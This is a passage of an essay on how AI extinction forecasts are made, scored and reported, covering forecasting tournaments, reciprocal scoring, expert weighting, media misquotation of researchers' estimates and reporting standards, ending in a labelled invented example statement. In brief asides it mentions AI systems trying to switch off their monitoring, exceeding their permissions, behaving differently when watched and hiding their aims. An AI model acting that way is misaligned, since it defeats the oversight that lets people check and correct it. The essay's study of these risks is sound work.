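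The experts' advantage also disappeared when they forecast the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts may simply expect more change in the technology they study, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

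The institute also looked at whether the more accurate participants were more worried about the long run. It found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100, none statistically significant. So the participants' records give us no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, or the reverse. Skill could still matter to long-run forecasts, because 38 answers on mixed subjects measure a person's skill only roughly, and a rough measure can hide a real correlation.

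Individual participants also did no better than if they had always predicted that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A test on which people can score well by predicting no change is poor preparation for judging extinction, since that rule would give extinction a probability of zero.

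More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking who does well on such intermediate questions, but calls extending the method to distant ones an open problem.

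### Paying forecasters to predict one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues developed the method behind the tournament's bonuses for predicting other people's forecasts. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer her answer comes to the other team's median.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can encourage accuracy if some of them are known to be conscientious and more research on the question brings people closer to the truth. Karger and colleagues discuss how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, a question that nobody alive will see answered. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number. Each could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research, and any of these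 numbers would win if all three chose it. But if two of them know that the third always does the research, and expect research to lead everyone to the same answer, they have to do the research too.

In June 2021 they tested the method on ten quantities that would be known by the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They analysed the answers of 1,284 people in three groups. The first group competed for prizes for being closest to the truth, the second competed for prizes for being closest to the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and the third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did about equally well, and both beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which took account of the whole range each person gave, the group predicting the panel did slightly worse than the group predicting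 the truth.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 11 single American policies and two policy packages would affect deaths from Covid-19. Karger and colleagues report that the teams' recommendations were largely similar and look sound in hindsight. That is encouraging, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy that the government didn't adopt. The finding that reciprocal scoring did as well as traditional scoring comes from the first study, where the outcomes were known, although Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to the work on Covid-19 policies.

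In that study, the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so people who tried to match their forecasts were indirectly aiming at the truth. If two teams use this method to forecast extinction, nobody on either team can win anything for being right.

Karger and colleagues' model of a forecaster's incentives helps to explain how this could go wrong. They assume that she cares about being close to the truth, with weight α, and about being close to the other forecasters, with weight π. Her best answer is then

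(α × her own estimate + π × the answer she expects from the others)/(α + π)

In the model, a forecaster's own research is her only guide to what the others will say, so she expects them to agree with her and reports what she believes. But the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that future participants will adjust those figures only slightly. Suppose a superforecaster believes the risk is 2% but expects the other team to stay at 0.38%. If the prize matters three times as much to her as the truth does, her best answer is (2% + 3 × 0.38%)/4, or about 0.8%.

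A larger prize would make this worse. In the model it leads to more careful research, but here it would move her answer even closer to 0.38%. If everyone reasoned as she does, a second tournament would show closer agreement without any new evidence. Organisers could check for this by asking participants separately for their own belief and for their prediction of the others' answers, although they could not reward honesty about the belief.

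### Catching someone who exaggerates small risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster with an excellent record might still exaggerate very small risks, and that no one could tell from her record. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million. How many questions must each of them answer before F has a 95% chance of a better average score?

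It takes about a trillion with the Brier score and about a hundred million with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened.

These numbers follow from G's minimum of 1%, which we can call ε. F's and G's forecasts differ only on events with a probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's expected log score is better by an amount on the order of ε. Averaged over all events, her advantage is on the order of ε², or one in ten thousand. With the Brier score, it is on the order of ε³, or one in a million.

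Luck has a much larger effect. The variance of a forecaster's score on one question is about 0.1, so over N questions her average score typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/N). For this difference to be smaller than an advantage of ε², N has to be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million questions. An advantage of ε³ requires around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

The arithmetic is sound, but the numbers are this large because Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G forecast different events. F can lose because the events to which she gave 60% happened less often than she expected, while G had better luck with hers. Tournaments normally ask everyone the same questions. In that case, F and G would give the same answer to 99% of them, and luck on those would affect both scores equally. With shared questions, F needs roughly 100,000 of them under either score, but only about 1,000 of those concern events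 with a probability below 1%, and a tester who cares about small risks can leave out the rest.

G's mistake is also fairly mild, since many of the rare events in the example have probabilities not far below 1%. A forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million is easier to catch. Suppose she gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none happens. If 1% were right, the chance of this would be only about 5%, as with the surgeon's 300 operations. For a forecaster who says 3%, as the median AI expert did about extinction, 100 events would be enough for the same test.

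It is hard to find enough rare events that are both independent and relevant. The answers to 300 questions about AI accidents next year would all depend on how capable next year's systems are and how carefully companies use them. If the 300 events fell into ten independent groups, and the events in each group either all happened or all failed to happen, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^10, or 90%, even if a forecast of 1% for each event were exactly right. Questions about volcanoes, bank failures and cup finals would be much closer to independent, but a forecaster could judge those well and still exaggerate the danger from AI, perhaps because her friends talk about it constantly.

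Scoring forecasts of AI progress is already complicated. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and that some specialists see nothing wrong with the forecasters' methods. Because AI capabilities tend to advance together, these specialists count the underestimates from 2022 to 2026 as one large error. Others think that starting from historical rates works well for most subjects but fails for AI. Deciding between these views would require something close to a second, independent history of AI.

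Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. They conclude that a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of her range. More exactly, they explain in a footnote, she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her range, not the median. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, she should report about 5%. But the score isn't making her exaggerate, because 5% is also the right credence for her to have, as it would be if she were drawing from one of two urns with those chances, chosen by a coin toss.

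### Weighting experts by their answers to other questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke's book *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) describes his method for testing experts before combining their answers. Along with the questions that interest the analyst, each expert answers about ten or more "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts don't. All the questions ask for quantities. For each one, the expert gives three numbers that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below.

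If she answers 20 seed questions and her percentages are right, the true value should fall below her lowest number about once, between her lowest and middle numbers about nine times, between her middle and highest numbers about nine times, and above her highest number about once. Her accuracy score is the probability that someone whose percentages were right would fit this pattern at least as badly by chance. A perfect fit scores 1. If the true values fall into the four intervals 2, 8, 7 and 3 times, the score is about 0.27. If they fall 6, 4, 4 and 6 times because her ranges were much too narrow, the score is about one in 700,000.

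An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are, and narrower ranges score higher. He multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off. In the following example, each expert has also stated a probability of extinction.

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Share of the weight | Probability of extinction |
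|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 65% | 1% |
| B | 0.27 | 2 | 35% | 10% |
| C | 0.0000014 | 3 | 0% | 40% |

The simple average of the three probabilities is 17%. The average using Cooke's weights is about 4%, because the expert who gave 40% had been far too confident on questions with known answers.

Analysts have used the method on subjects such as volcanic eruptions and food poisoning. Its early results looked very good, but in 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen objected to comparisons that used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke answered with a fairer test on 33 studies, setting the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions and judging the combined answers on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. They did better because they produced narrower ranges, though their answers were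 somewhat less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones.

This record is good evidence for the method when the seed questions resemble the questions of interest. For extinction, the seed questions should test judgments that an estimate depends on. Questions about AI systems' exam scores would mainly show who follows AI progress. Better questions would be about how often an AI system tried to switch off its monitoring in 100,000 test runs that a laboratory has not yet published, what share of one model's safety faults recurred in its successor, or how many days companies took to notice that a system had exceeded its permissions. A tester could start with the 75 forecasting questions about AI risk in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which were drawn from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters.

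Asking for a rate also makes forecasts of rare events easier to test. If an expert expects a kind of misbehaviour once in 100 runs and it happens once in 10,000, researchers can show with a single question that she exaggerated a small risk, instead of writing 300 questions or waiting for a disaster. The runs have to be representative, though, and the measured rate would be misleading if the system behaved differently when watched.

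Cooke's weights would probably have made little difference to the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction, since the more accurate participants were about as worried as the others. Seed questions more closely related to the dangers of AI might separate optimists from pessimists better than questions about hydrogen did.

### Forecasting smaller disasters

Forecasters can also be tested on less deadly disasters, because survivors could check the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, a project that Narayanan advises. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median answers of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.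 The experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which makes their probability for that date roughly 15%.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts' median depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
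|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which the institute launched on 11 September 2026. A group of leading language models estimates the chances of AI disasters ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. A public dashboard shows how the forecasts change. The models put the chance of AI killing a tenth of the population below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050.

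There is some reason to trust language models' forecasts on ordinary questions. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in forecasting current events, and others came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). A skilled human forecaster who works with one of the AI companies says such wins are "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competitions, but he still thinks AI forecasters are now nearly as good as the best human forecasters (Telling the Future, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

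That record comes from questions that resolve within months. The models may also repeat what people have written about AI risk, as Kauk suspected they did when estimating the chance of extinction. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year ago the models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chance of another. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing whether models can predict the effects of a decision in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Testers can replay the same game many times with one thing changed. They could also score forecasts of a civilisation's destruction, though the scores might show only how well a model understands Freeciv.

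Harford thinks we may be able to learn something about larger risks from the smaller disasters, but some of these are too rare for that. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gain certain abilities. By the rule of three, it would take 1,000 years without such an epidemic to cast serious doubt on the first figure, and 200 years for the second.

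Forecasts about cybercrime can be scored much sooner. The panel expects losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The actual figure will help show which experts understand how criminals use AI.

Some larger disagreements should also become clearer by the end of the decade. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. They are certainly not independent, but the estimates still seem hard to reconcile with the panel's 15% chance by 2031 of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The MIT estimates may be higher partly because the study counts intangible harms,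 such as the collapse of democratic norms. In 2030, people could still disagree about whether such harms amounted to a catastrophe.

Skill at forecasting small disasters should carry over only partly to forecasting extinction. Both require judgments about how careful companies are, how often AI systems misbehave and how quickly people notice. But extinction also requires that people fail to stop a system after it has done enormous damage, and smaller accidents include no examples of that. Small disasters may even make extinction less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters expected early accidents to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

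The panel's answers suggest that a disaster with 50 deaths would do little to settle the dispute about extinction. Superforecasters gave such a disaster a slightly higher probability than experts, although superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought extinction much less likely than experts did. If the disaster happens, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of 70/62, or about 1.1.

Poor results on questions that can be scored would be more informative than good ones. If a forecaster gave a 50% chance to each of a hundred unrelated AI accidents and only ten happened, we would have a reason to discount her 10% estimate for extinction too. If she had correctly expected about ten, we would know that she understands accidents with systems that people could still switch off, but not whether she can forecast extinction, which may involve systems that people can't.

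## Deciding whether to publish an estimate and what to state with it

If a forecaster publishes an estimate that nobody can test, other people will shorten it and repeat it, and some of them will get it wrong. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Within days, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* had quoted him exactly and GDN Online had paraphrased him correctly, but other outlets had changed the deadline, the number or the speaker.

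Most of the confusion involved Jacob Coxon's post, which Hubinger was answering. Coxon's post said "by the end of the decade" and gave no percentage. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, rightly attributed that deadline to Coxon. But the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* opens with a summary saying that Anthropic researchers, in the plural, estimate a more than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity "this decade". The article itself credits the estimate to Hubinger and gives his ten-year timeframe. The Irish Times told readers they had a more than 10% chance of being dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030, and attributed this to a "whistleblower", which fits Coxon better than Hubinger. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's post word for word but a few lines later restates it as a chance that AI will destroy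 us "by 2030".

The mistake was easy to make. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with three Anthropic researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", and gives the percentage further down, in Hubinger's post. "The decade" and "the next decade" also sound alike, though the decade had a little over three years left and "the next decade" meant ten.

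L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Toronto, kept the ten-year period but credited the figure to Coxon and dropped "more than", which turned a lower bound into an estimate. Leong (2026), *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed Hubinger's deadline to Coxon in its headline. Briefly's *Shut It Down* called Hubinger a former employee of Anthropic, where he still works. Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, also dropped "more than", and its summary adds that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's post. Read plainly, his figure already allows for whatever safeguards people end up adopting, so the added condition changes it into the probability of extinction if they adopt too few.

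Corrections would have come too late to matter much. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views by the day after the two posts appeared. That day, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the British prime minister Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI, according to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*.

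### The case against publishing

Gold thinks researchers should warn people about AI but leave out the percentage, because a percentage implies expertise and evidence that nobody has. He contrasts Hubinger with the epidemiologists who made forecasts during the Covid pandemic. They had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. His objection that Hubinger graduated from college only in 2019 is weak, since Hinton has worked on AI for half a century and still calls his own figure a guess. Gold argues more convincingly that extinction also depends on biology, infrastructure and government, and that knowing how AI systems misbehave doesn't make anyone an authority on those.

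In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she was an optimist about technology because her P(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%. Few people have a feel for very small probabilities, so a minister may think of both 1% and 0.01% as "small".

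With about 8 billion people alive, a minister who takes the numbers literally would count a 1% chance of extinction as 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance as 800,000. The higher figure could justify almost any expense, including that of halting AI development. If the minister also counts everyone who might be born later, even a tiny probability outweighs all other concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a slight chance of eternal hell outweighs anything one gives up on earth. The calculation is only as reliable as the probability used in it, and for extinction that probability is somebody's opinion.

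Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection remains that a state owes reasons to the people it restricts. Suppose a government bans the open release of powerful AI models because of an extinction estimate, and the ban forces a small firm to close. The official who has to explain this to the owner can't invent a justification for somebody else's estimate, so the forecaster has to provide one. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for less justification when less is at stake, for example when a government uses forecasts of AI progress to prepare for job losses.

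Carissa Véliz objects in The Irish Times that forecasts of doom may increase the danger, because frightened people freeze or hand power to whoever promises to keep them safe. This is possible, but frightened people also take precautions, and she doesn't offer evidence about which effect is larger.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want forecasters to publish their numbers, along with a clear account of their method and evidence. They hold policymakers responsible for misusing probabilities. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they wrote that they were addressing the people who receive the numbers, and were not trying to make AI safety advocates stop using probabilities. Gold, by contrast, argues against publishing the figure.

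### The case for publishing

People can read very different probabilities into a warning that gives no number. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had overseen the estimate, meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues, all of whom had agreed to the phrase, what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

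The same thing happened the day after Hubinger's post, when Semafor reported that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano added that most people could die. In 2023 he had put the chance of a takeover that kills many or most people at 10–20%. Without a new number, readers can't tell whether he has become more worried.

A 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but gave no figure for that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with its claim but praise its bluntness. Hundreds of people signed it, and someone who put the risk at 1% could sign alongside someone who put it at 50%. The statement therefore shows that many experts are worried, but not how much they disagree about the risk.

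Numbers also make it possible to catch inconsistencies. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. He also says there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and that he would raise his estimate to one in 1,000 if it happened. These figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of moving to one in 1,000 contributes one in 100,000 to his present estimate, which is ten times the estimate he gave. If he keeps the 1% figure, he must either raise his present estimate or say that the attack would raise it to no more than one in 10,000. If he had said only that the risk was "negligible" and that a big cyberattack would make him "think again", nobody could have spotted the problem.

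A series of numerical estimates can show a change that a verbal description would miss. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility" in late January, a phrase that would have suited any of those dates. Russia invaded on 24 February, which showed within weeks that the forecasts had been moving in the right direction. P(doom) estimates can't be checked that quickly, so this example makes the case for them look a little stronger than it is. If a researcher's P(doom) rises from 10% to 20%, her colleagues can at least ask what changed, though she may only have become more frightened.

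People may also assume that a researcher who gives no estimate thinks the risk is zero. Huang gives his 0% in public, so if the researchers who believe 10% keep it to themselves, his is the only number people hear. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. If he is right, leaving out the figure misleads the public about what insiders believe, even if the insiders are mistaken about AI.

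A speaker can be evasive with numbers too. Shendruk lists Sam Altman's P(doom) as ">0%", which rules out only Huang's answer of zero. Hubinger's ">10%" is better, but it also sets no upper limit. A lower bound makes sense when the speaker thinks 10% is enough to justify urgent action and doesn't want to argue about how much higher the probability is. But listeners tend to remember the 10 and forget the "more than", as L'Express and Maxwell did.

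### Who owes whom a justification

Narayanan and Kapoor think policies that restrict AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, and they conclude that governments should reject them. A reader objected in a comment under their essay that if nobody can reliably estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

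Narayanan and Kapoor give part of an answer in a footnote to their essay. They acknowledge that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk as well as to overestimate it. They find the reasons to underestimate less persuasive and set them aside, because people use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom. Anyone who wants those limits has to defend the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would want low estimates examined just as hard if anyone used them to argue for restrictions.

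This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a government may restrict AI simply because nobody has shown it to be safe. But it can't support the claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. That claim compares the chance of catastrophe under two policies, so it needs as much evidence as Hubinger's number does.

The answer also assumes that only restrictions impose something on people. A company that trains ever more capable systems exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, and it relies on that risk being low. Véliz compares this to the financial crisis of 2008, when bankers gambled with other people's money. If a government owes the owner of the small firm an explanation, the company seems to owe one to the people it puts in danger. One could reply that a free society lets businesses operate unless somebody shows that they do harm. The law treats most software this way, but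 it requires the operator of a nuclear reactor to show beforehand that the plant is safe. People will put the burden of proof on the companies if they think advanced AI resembles a reactor, and on the regulators if they think it resembles other software. Neither side can settle this disagreement by showing that the other's probabilities are unreliable.

### What other fields require

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, requires its authors to distinguish how likely an outcome is from how confident they are in that judgment. Its 2010 guidance defines "likely" as at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90%, and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. Confidence ranges from very low to very high, depending on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. When the causes of an outcome are poorly understood or can't be measured,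 authors should not assign a level of confidence. They should describe the evidence and the agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on. An author who followed this rule for AI extinction would probably write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no percentage.

The IPCC defines its probability terms, but readers can still misinterpret them. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and found that they took "very likely" to mean a probability well below the IPCC's minimum of 90%, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, which supports publishing numerical estimates where they exist.

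The guidance also warns that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. Both framings appear in the debate about AI. The Irish Times ended an article by reassuring readers that the odds of humans still existing in 2030 were almost 90%. Joseph Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* gave an estimate of about 5% by 2070, and a commenter objected that being 95% confident of no disaster seemed too confident. A forecaster can avoid giving either impression by stating both numbers.

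American intelligence analysts have a similar rule. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 defines "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "unlikely" as 20–45%. An analyst who thought there was a 10% chance of human extinction would therefore have to call it "very unlikely", which is correct but would reassure people far too much. The directive forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse "we have low confidence" with "it probably won't happen". It also requires them to separate information from assumptions, identify signs that would change their judgment, and explain how a judgment differs from what they published before.

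The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the range of opinion among reasonable people, and how far new information could move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor, who recommend Friedman and Zeckhauser's paper, think that forecasts of AI extinction do badly on the first two. The third affects whether a government should wait for more research. If a year of research might change an estimate of 10% to 2% or 30%, the government has good reason to pay for it before doing anything drastic, but waiting gains nothing if no research could change the estimate.

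*Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) lists 19 items, known as EPIFORGE, for published epidemic forecasts. Among other things, researchers should say whether they made the forecast before or after the events, share their data and code or explain why they can't, justify how far ahead they are looking, compare the model with a simpler one, and explain the uncertainty in ordinary language. Some items don't apply to a personal estimate, which has no code to share, but the person giving it can still say how far ahead she is looking and why, and explain her probability in ordinary language.

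Later researchers have turned the EPIFORGE list into a score. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, on maps of the risk from viruses that *Aedes* mosquitoes carry, gives each study from 0 to 2 points on nine criteria and rates the reporting "very high" above 15. A study can therefore score 0 on one criterion and still get the top rating with 16. Scoring extinction estimates this way would be a bad idea, because an estimate that doesn't specify the outcome is useless even with an excellent account of its method.

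These lists mostly assume that a forecaster has data. When she has only experts, the usual procedure is elicitation, in which an analyst questions them carefully to obtain probabilities. The engineer Granger Morgan, who spent decades doing this for energy and climate policy, recommends long individual interviews in a 2014 paper on the "use (and abuse)" of elicitation. The expert goes through the evidence before giving any number, then gives the highest and lowest plausible values before her best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Morgan also warns against using elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, and says that on some subjects even knowledgeable people lack the kind of knowledge that would let them predict. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that AI extinction is one of those subjects.

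The statistician Anthony O'Hagan is more hopeful. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), he argues that judgment enters every part of science and is always subjective, but that people can make judgments "as carefully, as objectively, and as scientifically as possible". In a method he helped to develop at the University of Sheffield, experts read the same summary of the evidence and write down their judgments privately. They then discuss their differences and try to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, which sets out a seven-step procedure, concludes that formal elicitation is one of the few options left when policymakers can't wait for conclusive evidence.

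O'Hagan's description of elicitation as "subjective but scientific" is accurate if "scientific" refers to how people reach the number. Two careful panels can still disagree, as the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament did after months of argument.

Official reports on AI have tended not to give a probability of catastrophe. RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risks, which the US government needed to comply with a 2022 law, calls the likelihood of a catastrophe from AI highly uncertain. It gives no probability, partly because AI might do most of its damage by making other dangers worse, such as pandemics or nuclear war. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes under Yoshua Bengio, doesn't give an overall probability either. Its 2025 edition records that some experts consider a loss of control implausible, some consider it likely,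 and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. The 2026 edition also describes this disagreement without giving a figure.

This caution is sensible for bodies whose numbers would be widely quoted. But "some think it implausible and some think it likely" is of little use to a minister. Such a report could include the spread of answers from a survey, labelled as opinion, without giving its own estimate.

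### What to state with an estimate

Most of the items that these fields require also make sense for a probability of extinction. Someone who publishes one should state:

1. The outcome, the deadline and the conditions, because a change in any of them can double the number.
2. The method, because people assume that a percentage comes from a calculation unless someone tells them otherwise.
3. A range and a level of confidence, because "10%" looks the same whether the speaker has studied the question for years or made it up that morning.
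4. The main reasons, so that a reader who finds a reason mistaken knows to discount the number.
5. What evidence would move the number and by how much, because otherwise the speaker can fit the same number to any news.
6. Her forecasting record, even if it is "none", because people will otherwise assume that a good researcher is a good forecaster.
7. Her interests, because listeners will guess at them anyway.
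8. Her earlier estimates, so that others can see whether she changes her mind when the evidence changes.

The first item matters even when the speaker seems clear. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous alignment researcher gives a 25% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it permanently disempowers humanity by then. A reporter could honestly call either figure the researcher's P(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus forecast of AI progress that gives a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They accept the number but think it means little for policy, because the question defines parity by results in graduate exams.

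The forecaster's interests are the hardest item to disclose. Axios and the Los Angeles Times describe critics who suspect AI companies of advertising the danger to raise their valuations, or to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. An employee can say that she owns shares, but that doesn't show which way she is biased, since a frightened government might also shut the company down. Friendships and reputation also influence estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor think a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause in the AI safety community, and hardly anyone would state under an estimate that their friends' views influenced it. Disclosure helps a little, but it should never replace examining the reasons for the estimate.

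The table applies the list to Hubinger's post, the 2023 survey of AI researchers (median 5%), the 2022 tournament and Carlsmith's 2021 report (about 5%).

| To state | Hubinger's post | Survey median | Tournament medians | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, deadline, conditions | Outcome and deadline; no conditions | Extinction or severe disempowerment; no deadline in the general wording | Extinction by 2100 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |
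| Method | Only "I personally think" | Yes, in detail | Yes, in detail | Yes, six steps |
| Range and confidence | Lower bound only | Spread of answers | Spread of answers | Results from about 0.1% to 40%; "highly-unstable" |
| Main reasons | One: no plan for aligning superintelligence | None with the median | Yes, participants' explanations | Yes, at length |
| What would move it | No | No | Only in a follow-up study | Shows which steps matter, but not what evidence would change them |
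| Forecasting record | No | Warns that respondents may not forecast well | Yes, since 2025 | No |
| Interests | Employer, but no financial interests | Compares industry with academia | Prizes, but little about individuals | Says the views are not his funder's |
| Earlier values | No | Yes, from earlier surveys | Yes, from earlier rounds | Raised to over 10% in 2022, without new values for the steps |

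Hubinger does worst, but he was writing a post on X and the others were writing long reports. More surprisingly, none of the four does well in the fifth row. Researchers who publish hundreds of pages on why they believe a number rarely say what would make them abandon it. The survey can't easily give reasons either, because a median isn't any particular person's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to ignore such surveys altogether. That is about right for a minister deciding how worried to be, but it goes too far if she only wants to know how many researchers are worried.

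An estimate can meet every requirement on the list and still be inaccurate. The tournament's two medians come from the same procedure and meet the same requirements, but one is eight times the other.

### A statement that would pass

Everything in the following statement is invented, including the researcher, her figures and her record:

> I put the probability that AI systems will have killed every human being by 31 December 2036 at 8%. I count deaths that people ordered as well as deaths that nobody intended. The figure allows for the safety measures I expect from companies and governments. I don't expect a worldwide halt to the development of more capable systems, but if one began before 2029, I would say 2%. This is my own judgment and doesn't come from a tested model, and my employer hasn't endorsed it. My first guess was 10%. I then gave a 40% chance to somebody building superintelligent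 AI in time, a 40% chance to people permanently losing control of it if somebody does, and a 50% chance to everyone being killed by the deadline if they lose control. Those multiply to 8%, which I trust slightly more than my guess. Someone could talk me into anything from 3% to 20%. My confidence is low because the evidence is thin and colleagues I respect give figures a hundred times smaller. I'm worried mainly because our tests of what a system is trying to do seem to get less reliable as systems become more capable. I don't go higher because I expect serious accidents first, and I think companies would react to them. Nearly all the risk I see comes after 2028. I give a 25% chance that by the end of that year independent testers will be able to tell reliably when a system is hiding its aims. If they can, I'll go down to 5%, and if they can't, I'll go up to 9%. I have answered 60 questions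 about AI on a public forecasting site, none of which resembled extinction. My average Brier score was 0.19, a little worse than the 0.17 for the site's median forecast on the same questions, and I mostly expected progress to be slower than it was. I work for a company that builds these systems, and I own shares in it. Regulation could cost it money or protect it from smaller rivals. In January 2025 I gave 5% for the same 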